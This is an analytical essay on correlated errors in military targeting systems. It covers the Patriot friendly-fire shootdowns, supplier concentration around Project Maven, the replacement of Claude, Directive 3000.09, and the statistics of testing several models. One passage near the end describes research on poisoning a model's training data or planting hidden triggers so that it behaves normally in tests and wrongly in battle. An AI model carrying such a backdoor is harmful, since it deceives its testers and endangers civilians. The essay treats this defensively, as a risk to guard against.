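The official summary does not explain the mistake. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* describes an Army report according to which electromagnetic interference could have contributed. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and a longstanding critic of Patriot, suggested a specific mechanism. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time an echo takes to return. If a pulse from another radar bounces off the same aircraft and arrives slightly later, the first radar can mistake it for an echo from something farther away:

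extra distance = speed of light × delay / 2

A delay of 0.1 milliseconds produces a range error of 15 kilometres. The false object moves as the aircraft moves, and at certain altitudes and distances between the radars it can appear to have the speed and descent of a ballistic missile. Postol presents this explanation as a guess in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, and interference in general has better support than his particular account.

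If interference caused the reports, the two batteries' errors were not independent. Suppose each battery had a 1% chance of showing a false missile in a given situation, and half of that chance came from a shared cause. Both would then show one about 50 times as often as if their errors were independent. Operators who did not know about the shared cause would trust the second report far too much.

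Postol's mechanism needs two similar radars in the same operating mode, so in his account the batteries' similarity helps cause the error. Using different radars might then reduce the total number of false tracks, whereas mixing models in the example of the 90 munitions changed only how the errors were distributed. But dissimilar equipment can interfere too. The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* lists surveillance aircraft, jamming pods and airport radars among the sources of false Patriot targets in the 1991 Gulf War. Engineers eventually dealt with the interference by changing the software and shielding the backs of the radars.

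### Which extra check would have worked

The table gives a judgement on four ways of adding diversity, based on the accounts of the inquiries and the press.

| Added check | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Second classifier using the same radar track | Only with different assumptions about missiles and IFF | Uncertain; the track itself may have been false |
| Different radar elsewhere, linked to the battery | Probably | Probably |
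| Another Patriot battery | Perhaps, if it was linked to headquarters | No, a second battery agreed |
| More time before firing | Probably | Probably, with a separate order to fire |

A second classifier would have done little to protect the Tornado if the programmers had received the same worldwide list of missiles. The board wanted much tighter criteria based on the known threat from Iraq. An army that had seen the need for tighter criteria could have replaced the old ones without paying for two versions.

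Whether a second classifier would have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown depends on what the radar data contained. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television report that relies partly on unnamed Army sources, says the crew could have called up data showing whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The interceptors launched before anyone checked. If that data was correct, a second classifier that used it might have stopped the launch. But if Postol is right, the false object's speed may also have looked like a missile's, and a different classifier would probably have made the same mistake.

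Riggs also describes another battery, about 100 miles to the south, whose screen changed the second F/A-18 from an unknown object to a missile. Its officers had more time, examined the flight data and held fire despite orders to launch. They had the same kind of equipment as the battery that fired, so the difference was how much time they had and how they used it. This partly supports the view that officers could have used the data to tell the aircraft from a missile, though the account relies on unnamed sources, which are not strong evidence.

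A different type of radar in a different location is the most promising addition for both cases. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) notes that US radar planes were tracking friendly aircraft and could, in theory, have told the batteries to hold fire. The Defense Science Board found that the communication links needed to do this, and the ability to match tracks from different sensors, did not exist. US forces therefore already had diverse sensors but could not use one to check another.

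Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the board expected the software to reclassify the aircraft as its flight path changed. But some real missiles leave little time to wait. According to the Arms Control Association, a battery has to detect and engage the short-range FROG-7 missile within about 90 seconds. A munition looking for launchers rarely has so little time, so a slower rule suits it better.

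Adding another person to the crew would not by itself have provided an independent check. Each battery already had two operators who confirmed targets together, but in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, a manager at Raytheon, the manufacturer, said that both see exactly the same display in a busy battle. A second person could notice that the first had misread the display, but neither could easily see that the display itself was wrong.

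Experience could make people rely less on the machine. Riggs reports that on the day after White's death, the battery that had shot him down saw fifteen missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with its command centre and was allowed to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Sources told him the tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

### What the investigators changed

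The British recommendations mostly made existing checks more reliable. The commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF test with a controller after take-off and the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of IFF failure. The board also asked for closer coordination between flight planners and those who ran operations, because the planners had set the Tornado's route without considering the batteries' positions.

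The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, which had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and improving the links between air defence systems. It also suggested safe return corridors, which provide evidence that does not depend on the transponder, although a false track displaced by 15 kilometres could fall outside the corridor. The Board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

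According to Hawley, the Air Force responded immediately to the F/A-18's loss by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. He thinks this effectively took them out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. By luck, no more missiles arrived that they needed to shoot down. If commanders had had a second type of battery without the same fault, they could have restricted only the Patriots.

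The Army later changed its procedures to add oversight and taught crews to question the system's classifications. In 2017, Hawley thought this insufficient because training was not much longer and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. Units had switched from automatic to manual firing during the 1991 war, and Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. According to an Army document cited by Riggs, a battery in Jordan saw false missiles before the 2003 invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines.

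Friendly fire has continued with other crews and systems. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes a Navy investigation that blamed poor joint training and a lack of forceful backup among the crew. People ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. In March 2026, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* reported that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three US fighters during Iranian attacks. All six crew members survived, and the cause was still under investigation when CENTCOM made the announcement.

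### Written rules and learned models

The British board could examine the criteria in the Patriot computer and object that they were too broad. A neural network has millions of weights, and no single weight contains a rule such as "pipes on a truck mean a launcher". The Patriot error was therefore easier to diagnose, and probably easier to correct, than a systematic error in a learned model. Retraining a network to recognise pipe trucks can also change how it classifies other vehicles, so the army would have to test it again.

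The Patriot rule could have caused the same error again, as a network's blind spot can. The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for its return, so any other aircraft on that route with a silent transponder might have met the same criteria. Working transponders would have hidden the flaw on other flights.

The human checks also remain dependent when the label on the screen comes from a network instead of a rule, since the source does not matter to the operator. Hawley warns that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. An operator who sees only a munition's label and confidence score is in a similar position to a Patriot crew looking at a missile symbol.

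Both kinds of software can also be tuned for conditions different from those in which they are used. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every ballistic missile engaged. Suppose the three classifiers in the earlier voting example, with a shared fraction of 30% and a unanimity rule, were used in a farming district with 4,000 civilian vehicles for every launcher. At the error rates in that example, the weapons would attack about 31 civilian vehicles for every launcher they hit.

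## Project Maven and dependence on a few suppliers

The Patriot shootdowns involved one type of battery and one manufacturer's software. The US military now does much of its targeting through a single platform, the Maven Smart System, developed by the software company Palantir. More than 100,000 people use it. Maven recommends targets and people decide whether to attack them, so it is not an autonomous weapon. But it shows how much a military can depend on a few AI suppliers, and autonomous weapons from different contractors could depend on the same suppliers.

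### From drone video to lists of targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with the video from its drones. Google was the first AI contractor. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and the company did not renew the contract. Palantir later became the main contractor.

The Tom's Hardware article *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes a platform that takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones, radar and infrared sensors. Computer vision models detect and classify objects. On the screen, yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component proposes a weapon for each target.

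Language models let people question Maven in ordinary English, and until 2026 the system relied on Anthropic's Claude for this. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* reports that, according to the BBC's sources, data from Maven also went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets. If a vision model had already mislabelled a truck, the language model might have treated the label as fact.

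Much less is public about who makes the vision models, even though they are the part that would mislabel the farm truck with pipes in its rack. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying in September 2026 that "we're developing those algorithms", a remark that names no companies.

Maven has spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) described a contract for thousands of users at five combatant commands. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000. Some may seldom log in, since Tom's Hardware counted only about 20,000 active users in the spring. In October the Marine Corps extended access to all its commands. Officials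 credit Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. They have not said how many objects it misidentified.

Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue, however, in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such a system has already shaped the decision before a person sees it. An intelligence official has said that Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 20 people reviewed them all, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. The strikes in Iran averaged about 14 an hour, well below that capacity, so commanders could allow more time. More time helps only if the reviewer has evidence besides the image that misled the model.

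### What two rival products may share

If an army buys autonomous munitions from two contractors, their models could have learned the same mistake from any of several sources, some much better documented than others.

Both contractors need pictures of military vehicles, which are harder to collect than pictures of everyday objects. Researchers have widely used one US Army database, but whether particular weapons makers train on it can only be inferred. Mazol gave another reason to expect overlap, saying that the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data. So contractors who want classified pictures probably depend on the same government collections and the same few secure sites.

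The models' training labels may also come from one source. Maven began as a programme for labelling drone imagery, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). If the Pentagon gave its labelled pictures to both contractors, both models would learn the labellers' mistakes. Contractors who collect their own pictures could still hire the same labelling firm. These are inferences, because suppliers seldom disclose who labelled their data.

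There is better evidence that military products borrow from civilian research, though it concerns the field as a whole. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) list military AI systems from several countries and report that many rely on civilian models and tools. A and B could both start from one public vision network and retrain it on military pictures. If that network responds to pipes and launch tubes in the same way, both products may still confuse them after retraining. No public evidence shows that any two particular weapons started from the same network.

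Claude's role in Maven is well documented, but a small munition is unlikely to carry a language model. A and B could still share one indirectly if it was used to label pictures or write code for both.

Shared suppliers are easiest to see at the platform level. DefenseScoop's *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026) reports that Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril split the orders for an Army intelligence ground station. Anduril has also announced an award of up to $1.8 billion for the Army's new command system, and The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* notes that Palantir software is part of that system's data layer. NATO has its own version of Maven. Two products on one platform can run different vision models, so they do not necessarily share blind spots. But if the platform attached the wrong coordinates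 to a picture, every model's correct label would end up in the wrong place.

A shared cloud provider mainly creates a risk of simultaneous outages. It would cause wrong labels only through something like an intruder altering the models stored there.

The buyer controls the requirements, the last shared element. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that one Pentagon office oversee Maven and that the Army handle future contracts with Palantir. A central office would probably also give competing contractors the same list of target classes, though this is an inference.

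These elements matter because they determine the shared fraction. In the example of the 90 munitions, each model has a 10% chance of the pipe-truck blind spot. Suppose that 4 of the 10 percentage points come from missing pictures, 3 from the labels and class list, 2 from the pretrained network, and 1 from the contractor's own training. If c is the part that three contractors have in common, the chance that all three models have the blind spot is:

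P(all three) = c + (1 − c) × q³, where q = (0.1 − c) / (1 − c)

If the contractors share everything except their own training, c is 9 points and the chance is 9.0%. Using different pretrained networks lowers the chance to 7.0%. If each contractor also collects its own pictures, and the collections are equally good, the chance falls to 3.0%. Fully independent models would have a 0.1% chance. The split is invented, and a real one would be hard to estimate, but every case has three contractors. Counting company names is therefore a poor way to judge how much protection a mixed fleet gives.

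### Seven months to replace a language model

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts of up to $200 million each with four US AI companies, including Anthropic. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, describes how the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic broke down. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 27 February 2026, the day before the US and Israel attacked Iran, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for phasing it out.

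Reports differ on how hard it would be to replace Claude in Maven. Scientific American quoted a source close to Palantir who called it "simple to swap out the models". But according to The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026), Palantir had used Claude to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, so it would have to rebuild parts of the software as well as replace the model.

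By May, xAI, Google and six other companies had agreed to supply classified systems. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was testing models by OpenAI, Google and xAI. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports Michael's view that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster.

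The BBC's sources gave a different account. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department was still using Claude, including in operations against Iran, the week before it announced that it had stopped. Both accounts could be partly right if some units switched earlier than others. The Marine Corps, for instance, had already told Janes in March that it would not use Claude in Maven.

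Either way, full removal took about seven months and missed the August deadline. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official at Georgetown University, said the delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play". *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the change had not disrupted operations. Sankar's company made the change, and there seems to be no public, independent comparison of Maven's accuracy before and after.

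The case suggests that a military can replace a language model during a war if several companies sell close substitutes. It is weaker evidence about vision models. They have a simpler job, turning pictures into labelled boxes, so a new one may be easier to connect. But fewer companies are likely to have suitable models, and the army would have to find the new model's blind spots before trusting it in a weapon.

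Michael said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. This is an argument for being able to switch to whichever model is best over time. Protection against shared errors instead requires models that err differently at the same time, and Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate language models tend to make the same mistakes. Michael also said that the new models had different strengths depending on the mission. If units choose models accordingly, Maven will come to resemble a mixed fleet, but he did not describe having several models check the same target.

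The dispute also exposed a dependence on suppliers that is unrelated to accuracy. On 25 September a federal appeals court let the Pentagon keep excluding Anthropic. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company "might manipulate Claude's design" to block military uses, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A California judge had sided with Anthropic in August over the government's broader restrictions. Whatever the merits of the case, a supplier's change to a model reaches every user who receives the update, which in a uniform fleet means every weapon.

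### Shared fixes and a single point of attack

Officials see the concentration as progress. Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Feinberg argued in his March letter that making Maven a formal long-term programme would speed up its adoption and give it stable funding. Stanley also said that the people who use Maven in operations improve its processes. On a common platform, those improvements can reach everyone at once, and testers have one system to examine instead of several.

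The Patriot cases support this side of the argument because in 2003 US forces had other radars but no links for checking the batteries against them. A platform that combines many sensors makes such a check possible. Ten unconnected systems might have had more diverse errors, but nobody could easily have used one to correct another.

Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, argue that national security increasingly depends on the ethical standards and business decisions of a few technology companies. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an enemy who corrupts a model's training data can introduce errors that are hard to find afterwards, or a hidden trigger that makes the model behave normally in tests and wrongly in battle. If many products use the same data or model, one successful attack affects them all. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability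 to Control It*, warns that algorithmic errors can cascade without anyone noticing.

None of these critics has measured how often products from different military suppliers fail together, and the attacks that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe come from experiments. With more suppliers, each break-in would affect fewer weapons, but an enemy would have more companies to break into. The 90 munitions involve the same tradeoff between a rare total failure and more frequent partial ones.

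Hehir, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, also notes that when asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that had reportedly used AI and killed civilians, the Pentagon replied that it could not determine whether AI had been involved. This weakens the case for shared fixes. A common platform can correct a blind spot everywhere at once, but only after somebody has connected several wrongful strikes to one model. Without records of which model and version labelled each target, investigators may treat the strikes as separate accidents.

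The two sides are arguing partly about different components. Most of the benefits come from sharing the platform, data links and error reports, while the danger of shared blind spots comes mostly from the vision models and their training data. An army could therefore keep one platform and run several vision models on it, much as the Pentagon now does with language models, provided the vision models really are different.

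### What a buyer would have to ask

To find out whether two products are different, an army would need each contractor to answer questions such as these:

| Component | Question | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Which datasets did you use for training and testing? | Licences, classification and commercial secrecy |
| Labels | Who labelled the pictures, with what instructions, and did a model help? | Subcontractors may treat their methods as secret |
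| Pretrained network | Which model and version did you start from? | Its developer may not disclose the training data |
| Language model | Did one label pictures or write code, and which one? | The answer can change with each update |
| Platform and cloud | What happens to a picture before your model receives it? | Another company may hold the answer |
| Requirements | Did you merge or add any target classes? | Few, since the buyer wrote the original list |

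The army can answer some of these questions itself. According to an official message cited in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026), Maven contains data and interfaces that the Pentagon owns. If the Pentagon gave both contractors the same pictures, its records should show this.

For the rest it depends on the contractors, who have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Many companies can train a standard network, so a contractor's choice of data and starting model may be most of its advantage. A contractor also cannot say whether its product resembles a competitor's without knowing the competitor's secrets. Only someone who sees both contractors' answers, such as the army or an independent evaluator bound to confidentiality, can compare them.

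Even that would not cover the companies that supply the contractors. A developer who sells a pretrained model to both contractors has no contract with the army and may refuse to describe its training data. Two contractors could honestly name different starting models without knowing that one had been built from the other. The case of Google's and Writer's language models, which gave nearly identical wrong answers, shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish such a link.

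It is unclear how much the Pentagon already knows about its vendors' models. *Pentagon AI vendor concentration paradox*, a tally of contracts on the blog Live in the Future and so a weak source, lists the model suppliers behind Anduril's Lattice command software as undisclosed, but the Pentagon may know their names. The Pentagon's purchasing has also become faster. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports Stanley's statement that it now sometimes selects vendors in under ten days, partly from short videos. Tracing a model's training data through several subcontractors in that time would be difficult.

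Rosen and Anderson-Samways want purchasing standards that require resistance to manipulation, readable records of a system's reasoning and a declaration of what its makers cannot explain. These standards would improve each product separately, but two products could meet all of them and still share a pretrained network. A buyer of a mixed fleet would also need a clause requiring contractors to disclose their sources and report any change.

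If contractors refuse to disclose what their models were built from, the army can still measure shared failures in its own tests. Disclosure would help most with objects that nobody thought to test. If testers knew that both models had started from the same public network, they could look for weaknesses in that network, then photograph real trucks with and without pipes to see whether the two models had inherited those weaknesses.

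## US Directive 3000.09 and the cost of testing several versions

An army that wants to measure shared failures has to do so within its normal testing and approval process. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose current text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive does not mention design diversity, so the cost of a mixed fleet depends on how the general rules for a weapon apply when it comes with several models, and on how many trials each model needs.

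### What the directive requires

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through verification, which checks that engineers built it to its specification, and validation, which checks that it does the job its users need. It must also pass realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon uses AI, the tests must show that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Any change after the first operational tests requires further testing to confirm that critical safety features still work.

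The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and makes the Pentagon's research and engineering chief responsible for work on minimum thresholds.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, that the planned tests match the harm a mistake could do, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before fielding, they also check that somebody will monitor it in use. The deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

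A munition that searches an area for rocket launchers would need this senior review. To count as semi-autonomous, it would have to attack only individual targets or a specific group, such as one tank formation, that an operator had selected. Weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision are exempt from the senior review but not from the testing rules. This exemption probably covers a Patriot battery intercepting missiles.

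An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Under the directive, it is unclear whether adding a second vision model to the same munition counts as such a change. A contractor could argue that a model with the same class list and similar scores leaves the weapon essentially the same. A reviewer could answer that the army is buying the model because it is different. Submitting all the models for review together would avoid this dispute. If they are submitted separately, models that are more alike fit more easily under the earlier approval but protect less against shared errors.

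The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. But Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says there are no known reports that the US has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon. There seems to be no public example of how reviewers would treat a weapon with several models.

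### A pending update and fewer testers

The directive did not change in 2025. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. No report of a new text seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 version probably still applies, although a revision could have gone unnoticed.

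*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would write the review process and testing criteria into law. Weapons would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would track failures and near misses in one repository. The draft largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Coons and Reed. The House committee's draft would only tell the Pentagon to update the directive.

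The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, sets standards for realistic testing and for retesting after changes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff roughly in half, and Liang reports that the latest budget request would cut its funding by two thirds. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

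Some of the testing may move elsewhere. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects a new office for unmanned systems to handle developmental testing and a task force for autonomous warfare to handle operational testing. Both would also be responsible for getting autonomous weapons to the troops, so their testers could face more pressure to approve a weapon than testers in an independent office would.

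The demands on testing are growing. The White House memorandum criticises dependence on single vendors and calls for the military to adopt models from several vendors quickly. It also orders standard testing methods within 120 days, which could save each programme from inventing its own. The Pentagon's separate targeting doctrine changed in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. Test results matter more when people decide less about each attack.

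### 2,995 trials for one model

Suppose an army requires that a model mistake fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a target. One trial is one encounter with a civilian vehicle. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p) to the power of n. Testers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p if they see no errors and this chance is at most 5%, which requires:

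n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1/1,000, n is 2,995. Three models with separate tests take 8,985 trials.

Good models can fail such a test. A model that errs on 1 vehicle in 10,000 has a tenth of the permitted error rate, but it has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 2,995 trials. If three contractors each supply such a model, the chance that all three pass at the first attempt is 41%. Testers could allow one error, but would then need about 4,740 trials per model.

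The calculation also assumes that testers sample vehicles at random from the conditions in which the model will be used. A hundred frames of one truck count as roughly one trial, and results from one region may mean little in another. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston that would do badly on images of Russia or Germany.

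Testing three models can cost less than three times as much as testing one. If the trials use recordings, the army can collect and label 2,995 encounters once and run every model on them, which also shows how often the models err on the same encounter. The cost triples mainly for trials that need the munition itself, such as flights against an opponent using decoys. Models that use different sensors also need recordings from each sensor.

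### Why testing cannot establish independence

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be far too high for a weapon. In the farming district with 4,000 civilian vehicles for every launcher, it would mean four wrongful engagements per launcher. At 1 in 100,000, there would be one for every 25 launchers.

Requiring two models to agree could lower the error rate, but showing that it does takes many more trials. If each model errs on 1 vehicle in 1,000 and the errors are independent, both err on 1 vehicle in a million. Even if they err together ten times as often, the rate is 1 in 100,000. Showing that they fail together less than once in 100,000 trials takes 299,572 trials without a coincident failure, a hundred times as many as each model needed alone. Showing a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials.

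Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument about life-critical software in the early 1990s. They began by noting that nobody can test a program long enough to show a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. At 95% confidence, this takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 computers running continuously. A developer might therefore build several versions, test each to a modest level and multiply their failure rates. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and the launch interceptor experiment had shown that developers cannot assume independence. To check for it, the developer must measure how often the versions fail together. That is the failure rate of the combined system, so measuring it takes as long as the test the developer was trying to avoid.

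Testing model B only on objects that model A gets wrong barely reduces the number of encounters needed. If testers collect 29 vehicles that A misidentifies and B gets all of them right, they can say with 95% confidence that B shares fewer than 10% of A's errors. If A errs on 1 vehicle in 1,000, the two models err together on fewer than 1 in 10,000. But finding 29 of A's errors takes about 29,000 random encounters, and testing the pair directly for a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. Engineers can find A's errors faster by choosing difficult scenes, but B may perform differently on those scenes than on A's ordinary errors.

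Testing exposes dependence much better when errors are common, as they are in perception models. If two models each misidentify 2% of civilian vehicles, independence predicts 4 shared errors in 10,000 vehicles. With a shared fraction of 30%, testers would see about 62, enough to reject independence. They can also set an upper limit on the shared error rate, such as 1 in 1,000, with an ordinary number of trials. Butler and Finelli's argument rules out claims about very rare shared failures, which an army would need in order to justify attacks among thousands of civilian vehicles by a vote of the models.

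### Approving a voted set or a mixed fleet

When several models vote inside the weapon, testers can treat them as one system. They record only whether the weapon as a whole would have attacked a civilian vehicle, so the result includes the models' shared errors and nobody needs to estimate the error correlation. In a mixed fleet, each model makes its own decisions and needs its own evidence. The table assumes an error rate below 1 in 1,000, no errors in the tests, and four updates a year to each model, each followed by a full set of new trials.

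| Trials | Uniform fleet | Two-of-three vote | Mixed fleet, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | 2,995 | 2,995 | 8,985 |
| Updates per year, all models on the same dates | 11,980 | 11,980 | 35,940 |
| Updates per year, each model on its own dates | 11,980 | 35,940 | 35,940 |

A voted set is also more likely to pass. A single model that errs on exactly 1 vehicle in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without an error. If voting reduced its errors 19-fold, as it did for the launch interceptor programs, the chance would be 85%. But passing would still show only that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, so the army would have paid for three models and could claim no better rate than if one good model had passed.

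The army could instead approve a mixed fleet on its average error rate, by spreading 2,995 trials across the three models. Each model would then get about 998 trials, which is enough to show only that its error rate is below about 1 in 330. Two good models could keep the average within the limit even if the third were bad, and the people exposed to the third model's munitions would bear the extra risk. Testing each model separately has a similar but smaller weakness, because three tests create three chances for a bad model to pass. To be 95% confident that all three models meet the limit, the army needs about 12,300 trials in total.

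Approving each model separately also gives no evidence about how often they are all wrong about the same object. The army can get this evidence by testing all the models on the same recordings, but the directive doesn't require it.

Testers must examine each new "operating state" of a weapon. A weapon that relies on a vote among three models could be running on all three, any pair or any one of them, seven combinations in all. If the weapon does not attack unless at least two models are working, testers still have to examine the four combinations in which it can attack.

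Newer Pentagon rules reduce the work of re-approving counter-drone systems that have not changed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order that lets officials reuse earlier test results and grant interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same "system, configuration and use case" unless a material change creates a new risk. If the Pentagon extended these rules to munitions, a fleet using a single targeting model would benefit most, because a different model would presumably count as a different configuration.

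### Updates, spare parts and operators

Each update restarts much of the testing. The directive requires testers to use simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible, and rerunning old recordings takes little work. But once engineers have used a recording to correct a model, it is no longer a fair test of that model, so each round of corrections leaves fewer recordings for testing. With three models, the army must also track changes from three suppliers. The White House memorandum requires contract clauses or other measures to stop companies from materially changing an AI system without the government's approval, so suppliers would at least have to announce such changes.

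Running different models on the same processor requires no extra spare parts, but using different sensors does. Suppose the 90 munitions need an average of nine replacement cameras a month, with random variation. A stock of 15 leaves a 2% chance of running out. If three equal groups use different cameras, each type needs an average of three replacements a month, and stocking seven of each leaves a 4% chance that at least one type runs out. The mixed fleet needs 21 spare cameras, 40% more, and still has a slightly higher chance of a shortage.

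Operators also have more to learn. The directive requires the services to certify that operators have been trained in what a system can do, and to provide training that covers its limitations. Suppose model A is unreliable in snow, model B in dense towns and model C at night. A crew that knows which model each munition carries can choose the right one, which is an advantage of a mixed fleet. A crew that doesn't know has to avoid all three conditions with every munition. Crews under pressure can lose track of such details, as a Patriot command centre apparently did with automatic mode in 2003.

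In a mixed fleet, an operator's experience with one munition is also a poorer guide to the next. An operator who has watched three munitions ignore pipe trucks may expect a fourth to do the same, but it may carry a different model. A voted set of models behaves the same way in every munition, so operators have only one pattern of behavior to learn.

### Finding faults by comparing versions

Having several versions also makes some testing less work. Engineers can run two models on unlabelled recordings and check only the pictures on which the models disagree, because at least one model must be wrong there. The reactor engineers compared their programs in much the same way.

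Suppose two models each misidentify 2% of civilian vehicles, with a shared fraction of 30%, and engineers run them on 100,000 unlabelled recordings of such vehicles. The models disagree on about 2,760 recordings. A person who checks those will find about 1,380 errors by each model, or 69% of that model's errors. Both models are wrong on another 620 recordings, which nobody checks because the models agree.

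If engineers then correct every error they have found without introducing new ones, each model's error rate on these recordings falls from 2% to 0.62%, but the remaining errors are all shared. The models now agree on every recording, which could look like proof of accuracy, and a vote between them would not improve accuracy. Checking some of the agreements helps to find shared errors. In the first comparison, 500 randomly chosen pictures on which the models agreed would have a 96% chance of including at least one.

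An army can test models this way without fielding a mixed fleet. It can put the same model in every munition and keep the others in the laboratory for comparison. It would still have to pay for developing the others, but would avoid the extra approvals, spare parts and operator training needed to field them.

### Grounding 30 munitions instead of 90

The army can ground part of its weapons only if it fields a mixed fleet. If investigators blame a model for an attack on a pipe truck, the army has to ground an entire uniform fleet until engineers have corrected and retested the model, but it might have to ground only 30 of the 90 munitions in a mixed fleet. Keeping the rest in use could matter a great deal during a war, and commanders may withdraw a faulty model sooner if doing so would not leave them without weapons.

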